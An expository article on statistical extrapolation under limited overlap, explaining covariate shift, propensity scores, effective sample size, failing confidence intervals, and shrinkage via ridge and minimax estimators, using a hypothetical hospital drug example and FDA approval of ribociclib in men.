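# Conservative extrapolation under limited overlap: when a learner should rely less on unevenly distributed features

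## Predicting for a group whose features differ from the training data

Conservative extrapolation means having a statistical model rely less on a feature when there is little evidence about what that feature does. This is needed because a model learns from the outcomes of one group of people, the source group, and then has to predict for another, the target group. Overlap between the groups is limited when some combinations of features, such as being male, over 70 and diabetic, are rare or missing in one of the two. Researchers study this problem in machine learning and in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action would change.

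In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference*, Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016) describe patient records in which almost no men took medication A. They write that any prediction of how men would respond to it is highly prone to error, and that "a more conservative use of the gender feature might be warranted." They use the example to motivate an algorithm that makes the model's representations of the two treatment groups more alike. One version of the algorithm gives less weight to features that differ a lot between the groups.

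### The example in numbers

Suppose a hospital has records on 500 women and 500 men with the same disease. Half of the women took drug A, but only 5 of the men did. Everyone else took an older drug, B. In causal inference, the drug is the treatment, the action whose effect we want to know. Every patient has two potential outcomes, one on A and one on B. The hospital records only the outcome on the drug the patient took (the factual outcome), not the outcome the patient would have had on the other drug (the counterfactual outcome). Giving a patient B this month and A the next doesn't solve this, because by then the patient is no longer in the same state.

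We now want to predict how the 745 patients on B would have fared on A. Only the 255 patients who took A have outcomes on it, so they are the source group, and the 745 are the target group.

| | Source: took A | Target: took B | Propensity score for A | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 (98%) | 250 (34%) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Men | 5 (2%) | 495 (66%) | 0.01 | 34 |

The propensity score, usually written e(x), is the probability that a patient with features x receives the treatment. The density ratio is how common a feature combination is in the target group (the patients who need a prediction) divided by how common it is in the source group (the patients whose data can inform that prediction). For men, the density ratio is 34.

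The last two columns contain nearly the same information. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, derive one from the other with Bayes' rule. For this question, the density ratio is (1 − e(x))/e(x), up to a constant that depends only on the sizes of the two groups. For men, (1 − e(x))/e(x) is 0.99/0.01, or 99, and multiplying by the constant, 255/745, gives the 34 in the table.

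If the researchers instead ask how the patients on A would have fared on B, the fraction inverts to e(x)/(1 − e(x)), the form that appears in *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies* (2025). For men, it drops to about 0.03. The hospital has plenty of data on men on B but little on men on A, and estimating the effect of A over B in men requires both.

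### Why a what-if question is a covariate-shift problem

Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs between source and target, but the relation of outcome to features stays the same. Johansson and colleagues showed that counterfactual prediction has this form. Let x be a patient's features and t the treatment. The observed sample follows P(x)P(t|x), where P(t|x) reflects the doctors' prescribing habits. Researchers need predictions for a sample that follows P(x)P(not t|x), which is the same patients with the other drug.

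The first factor is the same in both distributions, so they differ only because of how doctors assign the drug. In the hospital, the pair "man, A" makes up 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the observed sample but 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of the cases that need a prediction. The pair "woman, A" makes up 25% of each. If a coin flip had assigned the drug, P(t|x) would be one half for everybody and the two distributions would be the same, which is why randomised trials mostly avoid the problem.

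The definition also requires that the relation of outcome to features stays the same, which is an assumption about confounders. A confounder is a feature that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, use wealth as an example. Richer patients may have better access to a drug and also do better whatever they take, so the drug looks better than it is. If the records include every confounder, then patients with the same recorded features would respond to A in the same way whether or not they took it. Statisticians call this condition ignorability. Under it, the only difference between patients on A and patients on B that affects the prediction is their mix of features.

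Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that no test on the data can confirm ignorability. Suppose the five men got A because they were too ill for B, and the records don't show how ill anyone was. Their outcomes would then be a poor guide to the other 495 men, however the learner treats the sex feature.

The remaining condition is overlap, which means that every feature combination of interest can occur in both groups, or 0 < e(x) < 1. This is a weak requirement, since even the men's score of 0.01 satisfies it. Many authors therefore require e(x) to stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and from 1, which *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) calls strong overlap. Overlap differs from balance, which is the degree to which the groups contain each combination in similar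 proportions. The hospital has overlap on sex but very poor balance.

The problem is worse in real records because they have far more than one feature. When the model includes age, kidney function and past diagnoses, the relevant cell narrows from "men on A" to "men over 70 with weak kidneys on A", and even a large dataset can have almost nobody in that cell.

### Rare, absent, or changed

A model can do badly on a target group for different reasons. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) discusses a model that predicts whether people have a job. Trained on West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have a larger share of groups that also live in West Virginia but are hard to predict anywhere. It might have people whose demographics are rare or absent in West Virginia. People with the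 same demographics might also find work at different rates in the two states, which would be a change in the relation between features and outcome, not covariate shift. Surveying the missing groups helps if people are missing, but a changed relation may require new data from across Maryland or features that the model doesn't yet have.

A further distinction, between rare and impossible combinations, matters most for the medication example. More data will eventually supply a rare combination but never an impossible one. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) calls these practical and theoretical violations of positivity (another name for overlap). *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls them random and deterministic non-positivity, and gives hysterectomy in biological males as an example of the deterministic kind.

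An empty cell in the data could mean that men never get A, or that no man in the sample got it by chance. If each man has a 1% chance of getting A, a sample of 50 men will contain no man on A about 60% of the time. Finding out why the cell is empty usually requires asking the doctors.

Breast cancer drugs are a real example. Men account for about 1% of breast cancers, and trials have mostly left them out. *FDA Approval Summary* (Gao, Osgood and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to approve the drug ribociclib for men in December 2021. Two of the four trials behind the decision excluded men. A third, which tested ribociclib with the hormone drug fulvestrant, was open to men, but none enrolled. The fourth gave ribociclib with a different hormone drug to 3,246 patients, 39 of them men. Of the 32 men with measurable tumours, 15 (47%) responded, compared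 with 44% of patients overall.

The FDA approved both combinations, although the trials included few men for one and none for the other, ribociclib with fulvestrant. A few men had taken that combination in ordinary practice, but the agency found their records too limited to interpret. It relied instead on extrapolation, mainly on the argument that the drug's mechanism gives no reason to expect a different result in men.

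### What the data leave open

That argument about mechanism was necessary because the data alone can't provide even a noisy estimate for a feature combination that is entirely absent from the source group.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of feature values that can occur under it. Probability theory defines the relation between features and outcome only up to sets of probability zero, so changing the relation at values outside the source group's support leaves every average over the source group the same. The original and changed versions are therefore equally correct descriptions of the source. But if those values occur in the target group, the average over the target group changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that this average is then arbitrary.

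Suppose that no man in the hospital took A, that 60% of the women on A recovered, and that the target group is the 500 men and 250 women on B. If men never recover on A, 20% of this group would have recovered on it; if men always do, 87% would have. The hospital's records are consistent with both figures and with everything in between. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) draw the same conclusion for prediction in general in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. Assuming covariate shift is enough only if the target's support lies inside the source's; otherwise, they write, predictions "can be arbitrarily wrong".

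We can ask whether the relation has changed between source and target only at feature values that both groups contain. Elsewhere the source has no relation to compare with, so the size of the change is undefined and can't be estimated. For example, having no records of men on A doesn't mean that men respond differently to A, but without such records we can't tell whether they do.

A model will produce a prediction even for a group unlike any in its training data. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues describe a study in which only people over 30 received the treatment. A linear model will predict for a treated 20-year-old by extending the line it fitted to the over-30s. A tree ensemble, which averages many decision trees, will typically reuse its prediction for people near age 30. The two models may fit the over-30s equally well but give very different predictions at age 20, and that difference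 comes entirely from the form of the models.

Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions that can support predictions beyond the training data into three groups. The first is that one formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. The second is that some property carries over from seen to unseen values, for example that the outcome changes smoothly or only rises with age. The third relies on knowledge of the mechanism, which the FDA invoked for ribociclib. An analyst who accepts the model's output for unseen values is making one of these assumptions, even if they can't defend it.

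### Use the feature, use it less, or decline

If one of the five men on A in the hospital example recovered, compared with 60% of the women, what should the model predict for the other 495 men?

The model can use sex fully and predict 20%, or ignore sex and predict 59%, the recovery rate among all 255 patients on A. It can also use sex partially and predict something in between, or make no prediction.

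A learner might use sex less because one recovery among only five patients could easily be chance. But A may really work badly in men, in which case a prediction near 59% would miss the most important fact about the drug. Johansson, Shalit and Sontag acknowledged this risk, noting that unevenly distributed features can be highly predictive and that a model should not always discard them.

If no man took A, ignoring sex means assuming that men respond to A as women do. That assumption may be sensible, but it isn't neutral, and "conservative" is a slightly misleading word for it.

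Declining to predict avoids the assumption. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* that withholding a recommendation may be preferable when too little is known about a patient and errors have serious consequences. Gutman and colleagues build a clinical system that outputs either a treatment or "defer". Lei and Candès's method in effect declines too where the propensity score is zero, because its prediction interval there runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is valid but useless. The patient still needs a drug, so a doctor then has to choose one on other grounds.

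In practice people mix these responses. In *Male Breast Cancer* (2020), a guidance document for drug companies, the FDA accepts that results in women may extend to men if the drug's mechanism gives no reason to expect a difference and laboratory data or the literature support this. If a difference is a concern, as it may be with drugs that act on hormones, the agency may want clinical data from men first. Those data can come from small trials without a comparison group or from records of routine care, and either source would make men a rare group in the data rather than an absent one.

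## How error grows where one group is thinly represented

If the data include a few men on A, the prediction for that group is no longer arbitrary, but it is noisy, and we can calculate how noisy from the counts. Suppose the hospital also gives each patient a health score from 0 to 100 after treatment. Among patients of the same sex on the same drug, the scores have a standard deviation of σ = 10, so their variance is σ² = 100. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n, because adding n scores multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n divides the variance by n².

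If 50 men took A, the variance of their average score is 100/50, or 2. If 4 men took it, the variance is 25. For the hospital's 5 men, the variance is 20 and the standard error (its square root) is about 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the 250 women. If no men took A, there are no scores to average, so there is no estimate.

The first few patients reduce the variance most. A fifth man lowers it from 25 to 20, while adding any number of men to the 50 would lower it by less than 2. Adding women doesn't change the variance of the men's average, which would still be 20 if 250,000 women had taken A. More data on B would hardly help either. The estimated effect of A over B in men is the difference between two averages, so its variance is 100/5 + 100/495, or 20.2, and the five men on A account for 99% of that.

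### Predictions from a regression

Most models use many features at once and don't keep a separate average for each cell. In linear regression, the variance of the predicted average at a point x is

σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x

X is the source group's data, with one row per patient and one column per feature, plus a column of ones for the baseline. The vector x holds the same entries for the patient who needs a prediction, and the prime mark means swapping rows and columns. X′X contains the sums of squares and products of the columns, so it measures how much evidence the source group provides on each feature and each pair of features. The formula uses the inverse of X′X, so more evidence gives a smaller variance. It holds if the outcomes are independent and have the same variance σ² around the regression everywhere. Predicting a single patient's outcome, rather than the average for such patients, adds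 another σ² to the variance of the prediction error.

When sex is the only feature, x′(X′X)⁻¹x is 1 divided by the number of people of that sex who took A. It is 1/5 for a man, which gives a variance of 20, and 1/250 for a woman, which gives a variance of 0.4. If no man took A, the column for men contains only zeros, so X′X has no inverse and the formula gives no answer.

For a feature like age, the variance increases with distance from the bulk of the data. If 100 patients have an average age of 50 with a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance of the predicted average is 1 at age 50 and 10 at age 80. The variance at age 80 would be 10 even if nobody in the source group were older than 70, because the formula assumes a linear relationship.

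The same thing happens with combinations of features. Suppose 200 of the women on A are under 70 and 50 are over 70, while all five men are under 70. A regression that adds separate effects of sex and age predicts the outcome for a man over 70 by adding the gap between older and younger women to the younger men's average. The variance of this prediction is 100 × (1/5 + 1/50 + 1/200), or 22.5, only slightly more than the 20 for younger men, although no man over 70 took the drug. The variance covers only chance variation in the three averages. If age matters more in men than in women, the prediction will also be wrong by the difference between the two age effects, which the variance doesn't include. If the analyst lets the effect of age differ by sex, there is again no estimate for older men.

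### Weights and effective sample size

Researchers often want an average over a whole population, such as the average score if all 1,000 patients took A. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates this by counting each patient on A 1/e(x) times. Each man on A counts 100 times because men's propensity is 0.01, while each woman on A counts twice because women's is 0.5. The 5 men on A then represent all 500 men, and the 250 women on A represent all 500 women.

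This corrects the mix of patients, but a few of them now dominate the result. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) describes this danger for propensities near 0 or 1. If one man's score had been 30 points higher, the estimated average for all 1,000 patients would rise by 3 points, while the same change in one woman's score would raise it by 0.06 points.

The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision:

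(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the hospital, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 250 × 2² + 5 × 100², or 51,000. The effective sample size is 1,000²/51,000, or about 20, although 255 patients took A. If the target is only the 745 patients on B, the weights are 1 for women and 99 for men, and the effective sample size drops to 11.

Regression has the same problem because its estimates are also weighted averages of the outcomes, though the weights are less visible. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) derives these weights and applies the effective sample size formula to their absolute values, since some can be negative. In one example, the treated group's effective sample size was almost 98% of its nominal size, but the control group's was only 48%.

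The formula is a rough guide. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased samples, notes that it assumes no correlation between weights and outcomes. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, treats the squared deviations of the outcomes as unrelated to the weights. If the men's scores had a standard deviation of 20 and the women's still had 10, the variance of the weighted average would roughly quadruple, from 5.1 to 20.1, but the formula would still give an effective sample size of 20.

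*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that the effective sample size is also unreliable when the weights are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large weights occasionally occur. A small sample may contain none of them. For example, if none of 50 men happens to take A, every patient on A is a woman with a weight of 2. The effective sample size then equals the number of patients on A, even though the data contain nothing about men on A.

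A cleverer estimator won't remove the problem without further assumptions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, discuss a lower limit on the variance of any estimator of the average treatment effect that meets standard regularity conditions and assumes no particular form for the outcomes. For a large sample of n patients, the limit is 1/n times the population average of

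σ₁²(x)/e(x) + σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)²

where σ₁²(x) and σ₀²(x) are the variances of the outcome with and without the treatment among patients with features x, τ(x) is the treatment's average effect on those patients, and τ is its average effect on everyone. If A has the same effect in both sexes, the last term is zero and the limit for the hospital is 5.25. It would be 0.4 if half the men had taken A. Nearly all the difference comes from dividing by the men's propensity of 0.01.

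Error can grow where the source has few points even when the outcomes contain no noise, because the function being estimated can change unobserved between those points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, study a learner that observes an unknown smooth function without noise, but only at points drawn from the source. They prove that the worst-case error in estimating an average over the target grows at least in proportion to B, the cap on the density ratio.

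### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail without warning

The confidence interval may not be wide enough to alert the reader to this error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error tends to grow as data become sparse, but the analyst has to estimate it from the same few patients.

Suppose that 20% of men recover on A. The chance that none of the five men in the hospital recovers is then 33%. If none does, the estimated recovery rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%. Ma and colleagues say that such intervals "fail silently".

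Rothe (2015), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap*, proves that the accuracy of the confidence interval depends much more on the number of patients in the thinnest important cells than on the total. A thin cell does little harm if few people in the population belong to it. Rothe's simulation closely resembles the hospital example. It has 1,000 units, 500 for each value of one binary feature. Half of the units with one value were treated, and Rothe varied the number treated among the other 500 from 250 down to 2. The 95% intervals for the average effect were accurate when at least 25 of those 500 were treated. With fewer, the intervals contained the true effect less and less often, until the rate was almost 25 percentage points below 95%.

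When the only problem is a small cell, Rothe offers a fairly simple correction, which replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier based on Student's t distribution to allow for a standard error estimated from few observations. For an average of five normally distributed scores, the multiplier is 2.78, and using 1.96 would produce an interval that contains the truth about 88% of the time. Rothe's intervals can be up to six and a half times as long as the usual ones, though in applications they are more typically 10% to 30% longer.

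Collecting more data can reduce error less than usual when propensities can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as they may when features are continuous. Normally, an estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation* (Khan and Tamer, 2010) showed that without strong conditions on overlap the error shrinks more slowly, because the estimate depends on kinds of people who are extremely rare in the data.

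How much more slowly depends on how common very small propensities are. Ma and Wang (2018) worked this out for the weighted estimator in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*. They assume that the share of people with a propensity below t shrinks like t^(γ−1) as t approaches zero. If propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, γ is 2, and 1% of people have a propensity below 0.01. If γ is 1.5, the share is around 10%.

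At γ = 2 or above, the estimator's distribution approaches the normal curve as the sample grows. Below 2, the estimator has no finite variance, and its distribution approaches a Lévy stable distribution, which has heavy tails and is usually lopsided. At γ = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times the data. When outcomes are positive, the distribution is lopsided because most samples contain no treated person from the rarest groups, which makes the estimate a little low and the standard error misleadingly small. Occasionally a sample does contain such a person, whose enormous weight makes the estimate jump. The ordinary bootstrap, which gauges uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also fails when γ is below 2.

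This problem also affects doubly robust estimators, which combine weights with a model of the outcome. *Valid inference for treatment effect parameters under irregular identification* derives limiting distributions of the same stable type for them. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) proves that under very weak overlap no regular estimator of the average effect attains the 1/√n rate.

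Still, confidence intervals can have good coverage even when overlap is poor. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) reports a simulation that raised the share of people with propensities outside 0.05 to 0.95 from 1.8% to 29.9%. The largest weight rose from about 15 to 105, and the typical error of a doubly robust estimator roughly quadrupled. Yet its intervals still contained the true effect 94% to 95% of the time, because the samples with large errors also had large standard errors. At the poorest overlap, the average standard error was only 71% of the estimator's actual spread, so the good coverage was partly luck and may not carry over to other data.

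### More features, less overlap

So far, one feature has caused all the trouble. With many features, mild unevenness in each can add up to almost no overlap.

Suppose patients are evenly split between treatments A and B, and the records contain many independent yes-or-no features, each present in 60% of patients on A and 40% of patients on B. A patient with one of these features is 1.5 times as likely to be on A as on B, so the propensity is 0.6. Each further feature multiplies the odds by 1.5 if present and divides them by 1.5 if absent. With 100 features, a typical patient on A has 60 and lacks 40, so the odds of being on A are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. An ordinary patient's treatment can therefore be predicted from the records with near certainty, even though no single feature is badly unbalanced.

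D'Amour and colleagues turn this around and ask how uneven the features can be under strong overlap (their term is strict overlap), with every propensity between η and 1 − η. With p features, the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over the features, can then be at most

√(λC/p)

C depends only on η and the group sizes. For equal groups, C is 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix and measures how strongly the features move together. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, λ is 1 and the limits are as follows.

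| Number of features | Largest average difference, propensities within 0.1–0.9 | Largest average difference, propensities within 0.01–0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The differences are measured in standard deviations. With 10,000 features and propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, the two groups must be almost identical on the average feature, much as they would be in a randomised trial. Two groups can meet this limit and still lack overlap.

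Their results also suggest a way to check for strict overlap. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict patients' treatments correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. If a model predicts from new patients' records which drug they took, and is right 99% of the time, then some patients have a propensity of at most 0.01 or at least 0.99.

This creates what the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes as a tension between ignorability and overlap. Adding features usually makes it more plausible that the records include every confounder, but it also makes treatment more predictable. If the hospital's five men got A because they were very ill, leaving severity out of the model biases the prediction for other men, but including it shows that there are no data on A for mildly ill men.

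The dilemma is milder in some settings. If the features are highly correlated, λ grows with p and the limit need not shrink. If doctors choose the drug based on only a few features, overlap on those few is enough, however many others the records contain. But those few must account for all the confounding, which D'Amour and colleagues caution may be implausible. Assumptions about outcomes can also help. If A has the same effect on everyone, for example, researchers can estimate that effect where the groups overlap and apply it elsewhere.

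Sometimes the lack of overlap is partly an artefact of the model. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder, with overlap guaranteed. The analyst saw only many sparse features related to that confounder, much like the words in a document. Using all of them produced extreme estimated propensities and heavy-tailed weights, although the true propensities were moderate.

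Analysts can also miss a region where one group is absent. They often check overlap by plotting the estimated propensities of the two groups. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) does this for a health survey where the propensities range from 0.044 to 0.759. It calls the result "reassuring rather than conclusive", because a plot of one score can't show that every region of the feature space contains both groups. For example, a propensity model that includes sex and age but not their interaction could give men over 70 a moderate score even if none of them ever received the drug.

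## Why shrinking an uncertain feature's influence lowers error, and when it does not

A model can often lower its total error by accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. Suppose 96 women and 4 men took treatment A, and we want to predict the average health score of other men on A. The average of the 4 men's scores is unbiased but noisy. If scores among patients of the same sex have a variance of 100, the men's average has a variance of 100/4, or 25, and the women's average has a variance of 100/96, or about 1.04.

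Using sex partially means predicting something between these two averages:

women's average + c × (men's average − women's average)

Here c is the share of the observed sex difference that the prediction uses, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

The best c depends on how large real sex differences tend to be. Statisticians express this as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. Suppose the true difference averages zero across comparable drugs, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that its square averages 9.

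The women's average misses the men's true average because of chance (variance 1.04) and because of the sex difference (9 on average). The men's average misses it only because of chance (variance 25). The prediction gives these two averages weights of 1 − c and c, and the errors are independent, so the expected squared error is

(1 − c)²(1.04 + 9) + 25c²

The error is 25 if the model uses sex fully and 10.04 if it ignores sex. It is lowest, at 7.16, when c is 10.04/(10.04 + 25), or 0.29. Giving sex a small influence is better than ignoring it because even four noisy scores contain some information about the difference.

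Any value of c between 0.2 and 0.4 keeps the expected error below 7.7, so a rough idea of how much the sexes usually differ is enough to choose it.

If 50 women and 50 men had taken A, each average would have a variance of 2 and the best c would be 0.85. Shrinkage would then reduce the error only from 2 to about 1.7. The same formula gives a lot of shrinkage with 4 men and very little with 50, so nobody has to decide in advance that sex is a suspect feature.

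### When the true difference is large

The figure of 7.16 is an average over many drugs. For any particular drug, the error depends on the true sex difference.

| True sex difference | Use sex fully (c = 1) | Use it partly (c = 0.287) | Ignore it (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 25 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 points | 25 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 6.6 points | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| 12 points | 25 | 76 | 145 |

Partial use gives a lower error than full use when the true difference is below about 6.6 points. If the prior is right and roughly bell-shaped, about 3% of drugs have a larger difference. Shrinkage increases the error for those drugs. At a true difference of 12 points, the squared error is three times what it would have been without shrinkage.

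We can't reliably tell which kind of drug this is from four men, because the observed difference has a standard error of 5.1 points. If the true difference is 12, the observed one will fall below 6.6 about 15% of the time. If there is no true difference, the observed one will exceed 6.6 in either direction about 20% of the time.

The trouble at 12 points came from shrinking toward the wrong value, and outside knowledge can supply a better one. Suppose pharmacologists expect men to score 12 points lower on A, give or take 3. The model can then shrink the observed difference toward −12 instead of zero, and its expected error is again 7.16.

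Drug regulators face the same choice when they look at subgroups in a trial. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance for companies, describes estimating a drug's effect in a subgroup as a weighted average of that subgroup's result and the overall result. Analysts used this method in a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide to estimate its effects in Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world.

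The guidance also says that shrinking subgroups toward a common value is inappropriate if there is a reason, before seeing the results, to expect the drug to work better in one than in another. (Statisticians call subgroups exchangeable when there is no such reason.) For example, doctors would expect a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule to work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule. The FDA suggests including such known differences in the model explicitly, after which it may be reasonable to shrink whatever differences remain.

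With several subgroups, the data can help set the amount of shrinkage. The FDA's *Example Statistical Analysis Plan for Bayesian Subgroup Analysis* notes that observed subgroup effects tend to vary more than the true ones, because sampling noise adds to the real variation. In our example, the true sex difference has a variance of 9 across drugs, while the observed difference has a variance of about 35. The plan's model compares the variation between subgroups with the variation within them, and gives the overall effect more weight when there is less evidence that the subgroups really differ.

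That doesn't help much with sex in a single dataset, because four men and 96 women provide only one observed difference between the sexes. One difference can't show how much the sexes typically differ across drugs, so the 3 points must come from other data, such as trials of similar drugs.

### Ridge regression does this for every feature

Ridge regression applies the same idea to many features at once. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero.

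How far it pulls each one depends on the source data. Let s be the average squared value of a feature in the source group. If the features are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies the ordinary estimate of a feature's coefficient by

s/(s + λ)

If the features are correlated, the formula applies to uncorrelated combinations of them, called directions. Ridge shrinks the estimate more along directions in which the source varies less, and removes most of it where the source hardly varies.

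A column that marks 4 patients out of 100 with a 1, and the rest with a 0, has s = 0.04. If σ² is again 100 and n is 100, then σ²/n = 1. Without shrinkage, the variance of a coefficient is (σ²/n)/s, which is 25 for this column and 1 for a feature with s = 1.

Ridge also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each true coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance r². As Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, show, the best linear estimator is then ridge with λ = σ²/(n r²). The share of the estimate that it keeps becomes

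r²/(r² + (σ²/n)/s)

which is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the sampling variance. With r² = 9, λ is 0.11, and ridge keeps 0.90 of the well-measured coefficient and 0.26 of the thin one. The 0.26 is slightly below the 0.29 from before because ridge pulls the estimate toward a fixed value, while the earlier prediction pulled it toward a women's average that was itself a little uncertain.

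Analysts often rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1 before they run ridge, which can undo this effect. The column marking 4 patients in 100 then has s = 1 like every other feature, and ridge with the same λ keeps 0.90 of its coefficient. Rescaling amounts to assuming that rare features have larger effects. That may be true in some fields, but an analyst who wants a model to rely less on a rare feature should know that rescaling removes most of the shrinkage.

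### Why the target group drops out

The ridge formula does not use any information about the target group. It seems that it should, because the men matter much more if they make up 66% of the people who need a prediction than if they make up 2%.

Lei and colleagues prove that under this prior, the linear estimator with the smallest average error on the target is the same ridge regression, with the same λ, whatever the target distribution.

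Let t be the average squared value of a feature in the target group. If the features are uncorrelated in the target too, the expected error there is the sum, over the features, of t times the expected squared error in that feature's coefficient. We can choose each feature's shrinkage separately, and multiplying a feature's term by 10 doesn't change which amount of shrinkage makes it smallest. The result also holds for correlated features.

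*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) finds the same for ridge penalties. If the true effects are random and equally strong in all directions on average, the best penalty λ doesn't depend on how the features vary in the target. An analyst can then find the best penalty for the target by tuning on source data alone.

In this calculation, the reason to use sex more cautiously is that only four men took A. This differs from the reason given in the advice, which is that men and women are unevenly distributed. The case for caution would be just as strong if the target also contained few men. If men make up 66% of the target and 4% of the source, their density ratio is 66/4, or 16.5. Errors about men therefore count 16.5 times as much in the target's average error as in the source's, but this isn't a reason to shrink the sex difference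 more.

The result depends on the prior giving every coefficient the same variance. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive an equation for the best penalty when the true coefficients are fixed numbers and predictions are made within the source distribution. The best penalty depends on whether the strong effects lie in directions where the data vary a lot or a little. Because ridge uses one λ for all directions, the best value is a compromise that changes with how much each direction counts toward the prediction error.

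For example, suppose s is still 1 for the well-measured feature and 0.04 for the thin one, but their true coefficients are 0.3 and 3. Errors in the thin coefficient add little to the source group's error because the feature is so rare there. The penalty that minimises error in the source is about 9, which keeps less than 1% of the thin feature's estimate. If the two features vary equally in the target (t = 1 for both), the best penalty there is about 0.12, which keeps 25% of the estimate. The expected squared error on the target is 7.4 with this penalty and 9.0 with the one tuned on the source. So tuning on held-out source data can make a model too cautious about a rare feature that matters in the target.

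The argument also assumes that the linear model is correct. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) studies regressions that give source observations more weight when they resemble the target. If the linear model is correct, every degree of weighting estimates the same coefficients, and large weights mainly add noise. If the model is wrong, for instance because the true relation is curved, the best straight line for the target differs from the best one for the source, and weighting helps find the target's line. The paper's method averages over several degrees of weighting and is designed to move toward no weighting when the linear model is correct.

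### Guarding against the worst case

A prior is an assumption about what is typical. An analyst who doesn't trust that assumption can instead use the minimax approach, which sets a limit on how large the effects could be and chooses the estimator with the smallest worst-case error within that limit.

Lei and colleagues assume that the squared coefficients add up to at most r². When the source and target vary along the same directions, the best linear estimator in the worst case keeps this share of each ordinary estimate:

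(1 − λ/√t)₊

The plus sign means that negative values become zero. λ is now a cut-off rather than a ridge penalty, and the following equation sets it:

(σ²/n) × sum over directions of (1/s)(√t/λ − 1)₊ = r²

Unlike ridge, this rule shrinks each direction according to t, that direction's variation in the target. Source variation affects only the common cut-off. The table shows both rules applied to the two earlier features, with σ²/n = 1 and r² = 9.

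| Feature | Source variation s | Target variation t | Ridge keeps | Minimax keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variation in the target: well measured | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Equal variation in the target: thin | 0.04 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Unequal variation in the target: well measured | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Unequal variation in the target: thin | 0.04 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the last two rows, minimax drops the feature with plenty of evidence and keeps part of the one with hardly any. It does this because it minimizes the error under the worst possible true coefficients, given that their squares sum to at most 9. The estimate for the feature with little evidence is so noisy that minimax has to shrink it heavily, so the error is largest when that feature's coefficient has a square of 9 and the other coefficient is zero. In that case, dropping the other feature slightly reduces the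 error, because it removes the noise in an estimate whose true value is zero.

In this example, when both features vary equally in the target, minimax has only a slightly lower worst-case error than ridge (6.7 versus 7.4). But its average error is much higher (11.7 versus 7.5) if the coefficients follow the normal prior with variance 9.

r² means different things in the two rules, so the comparison is not quite like for like. For ridge, it is the prior variance of each coefficient, so the squares of two coefficients add up to 18 on average. For minimax, it is a limit on the sum of the squares. With a limit of 18, minimax would keep 0.41 of each estimate in the equal case.

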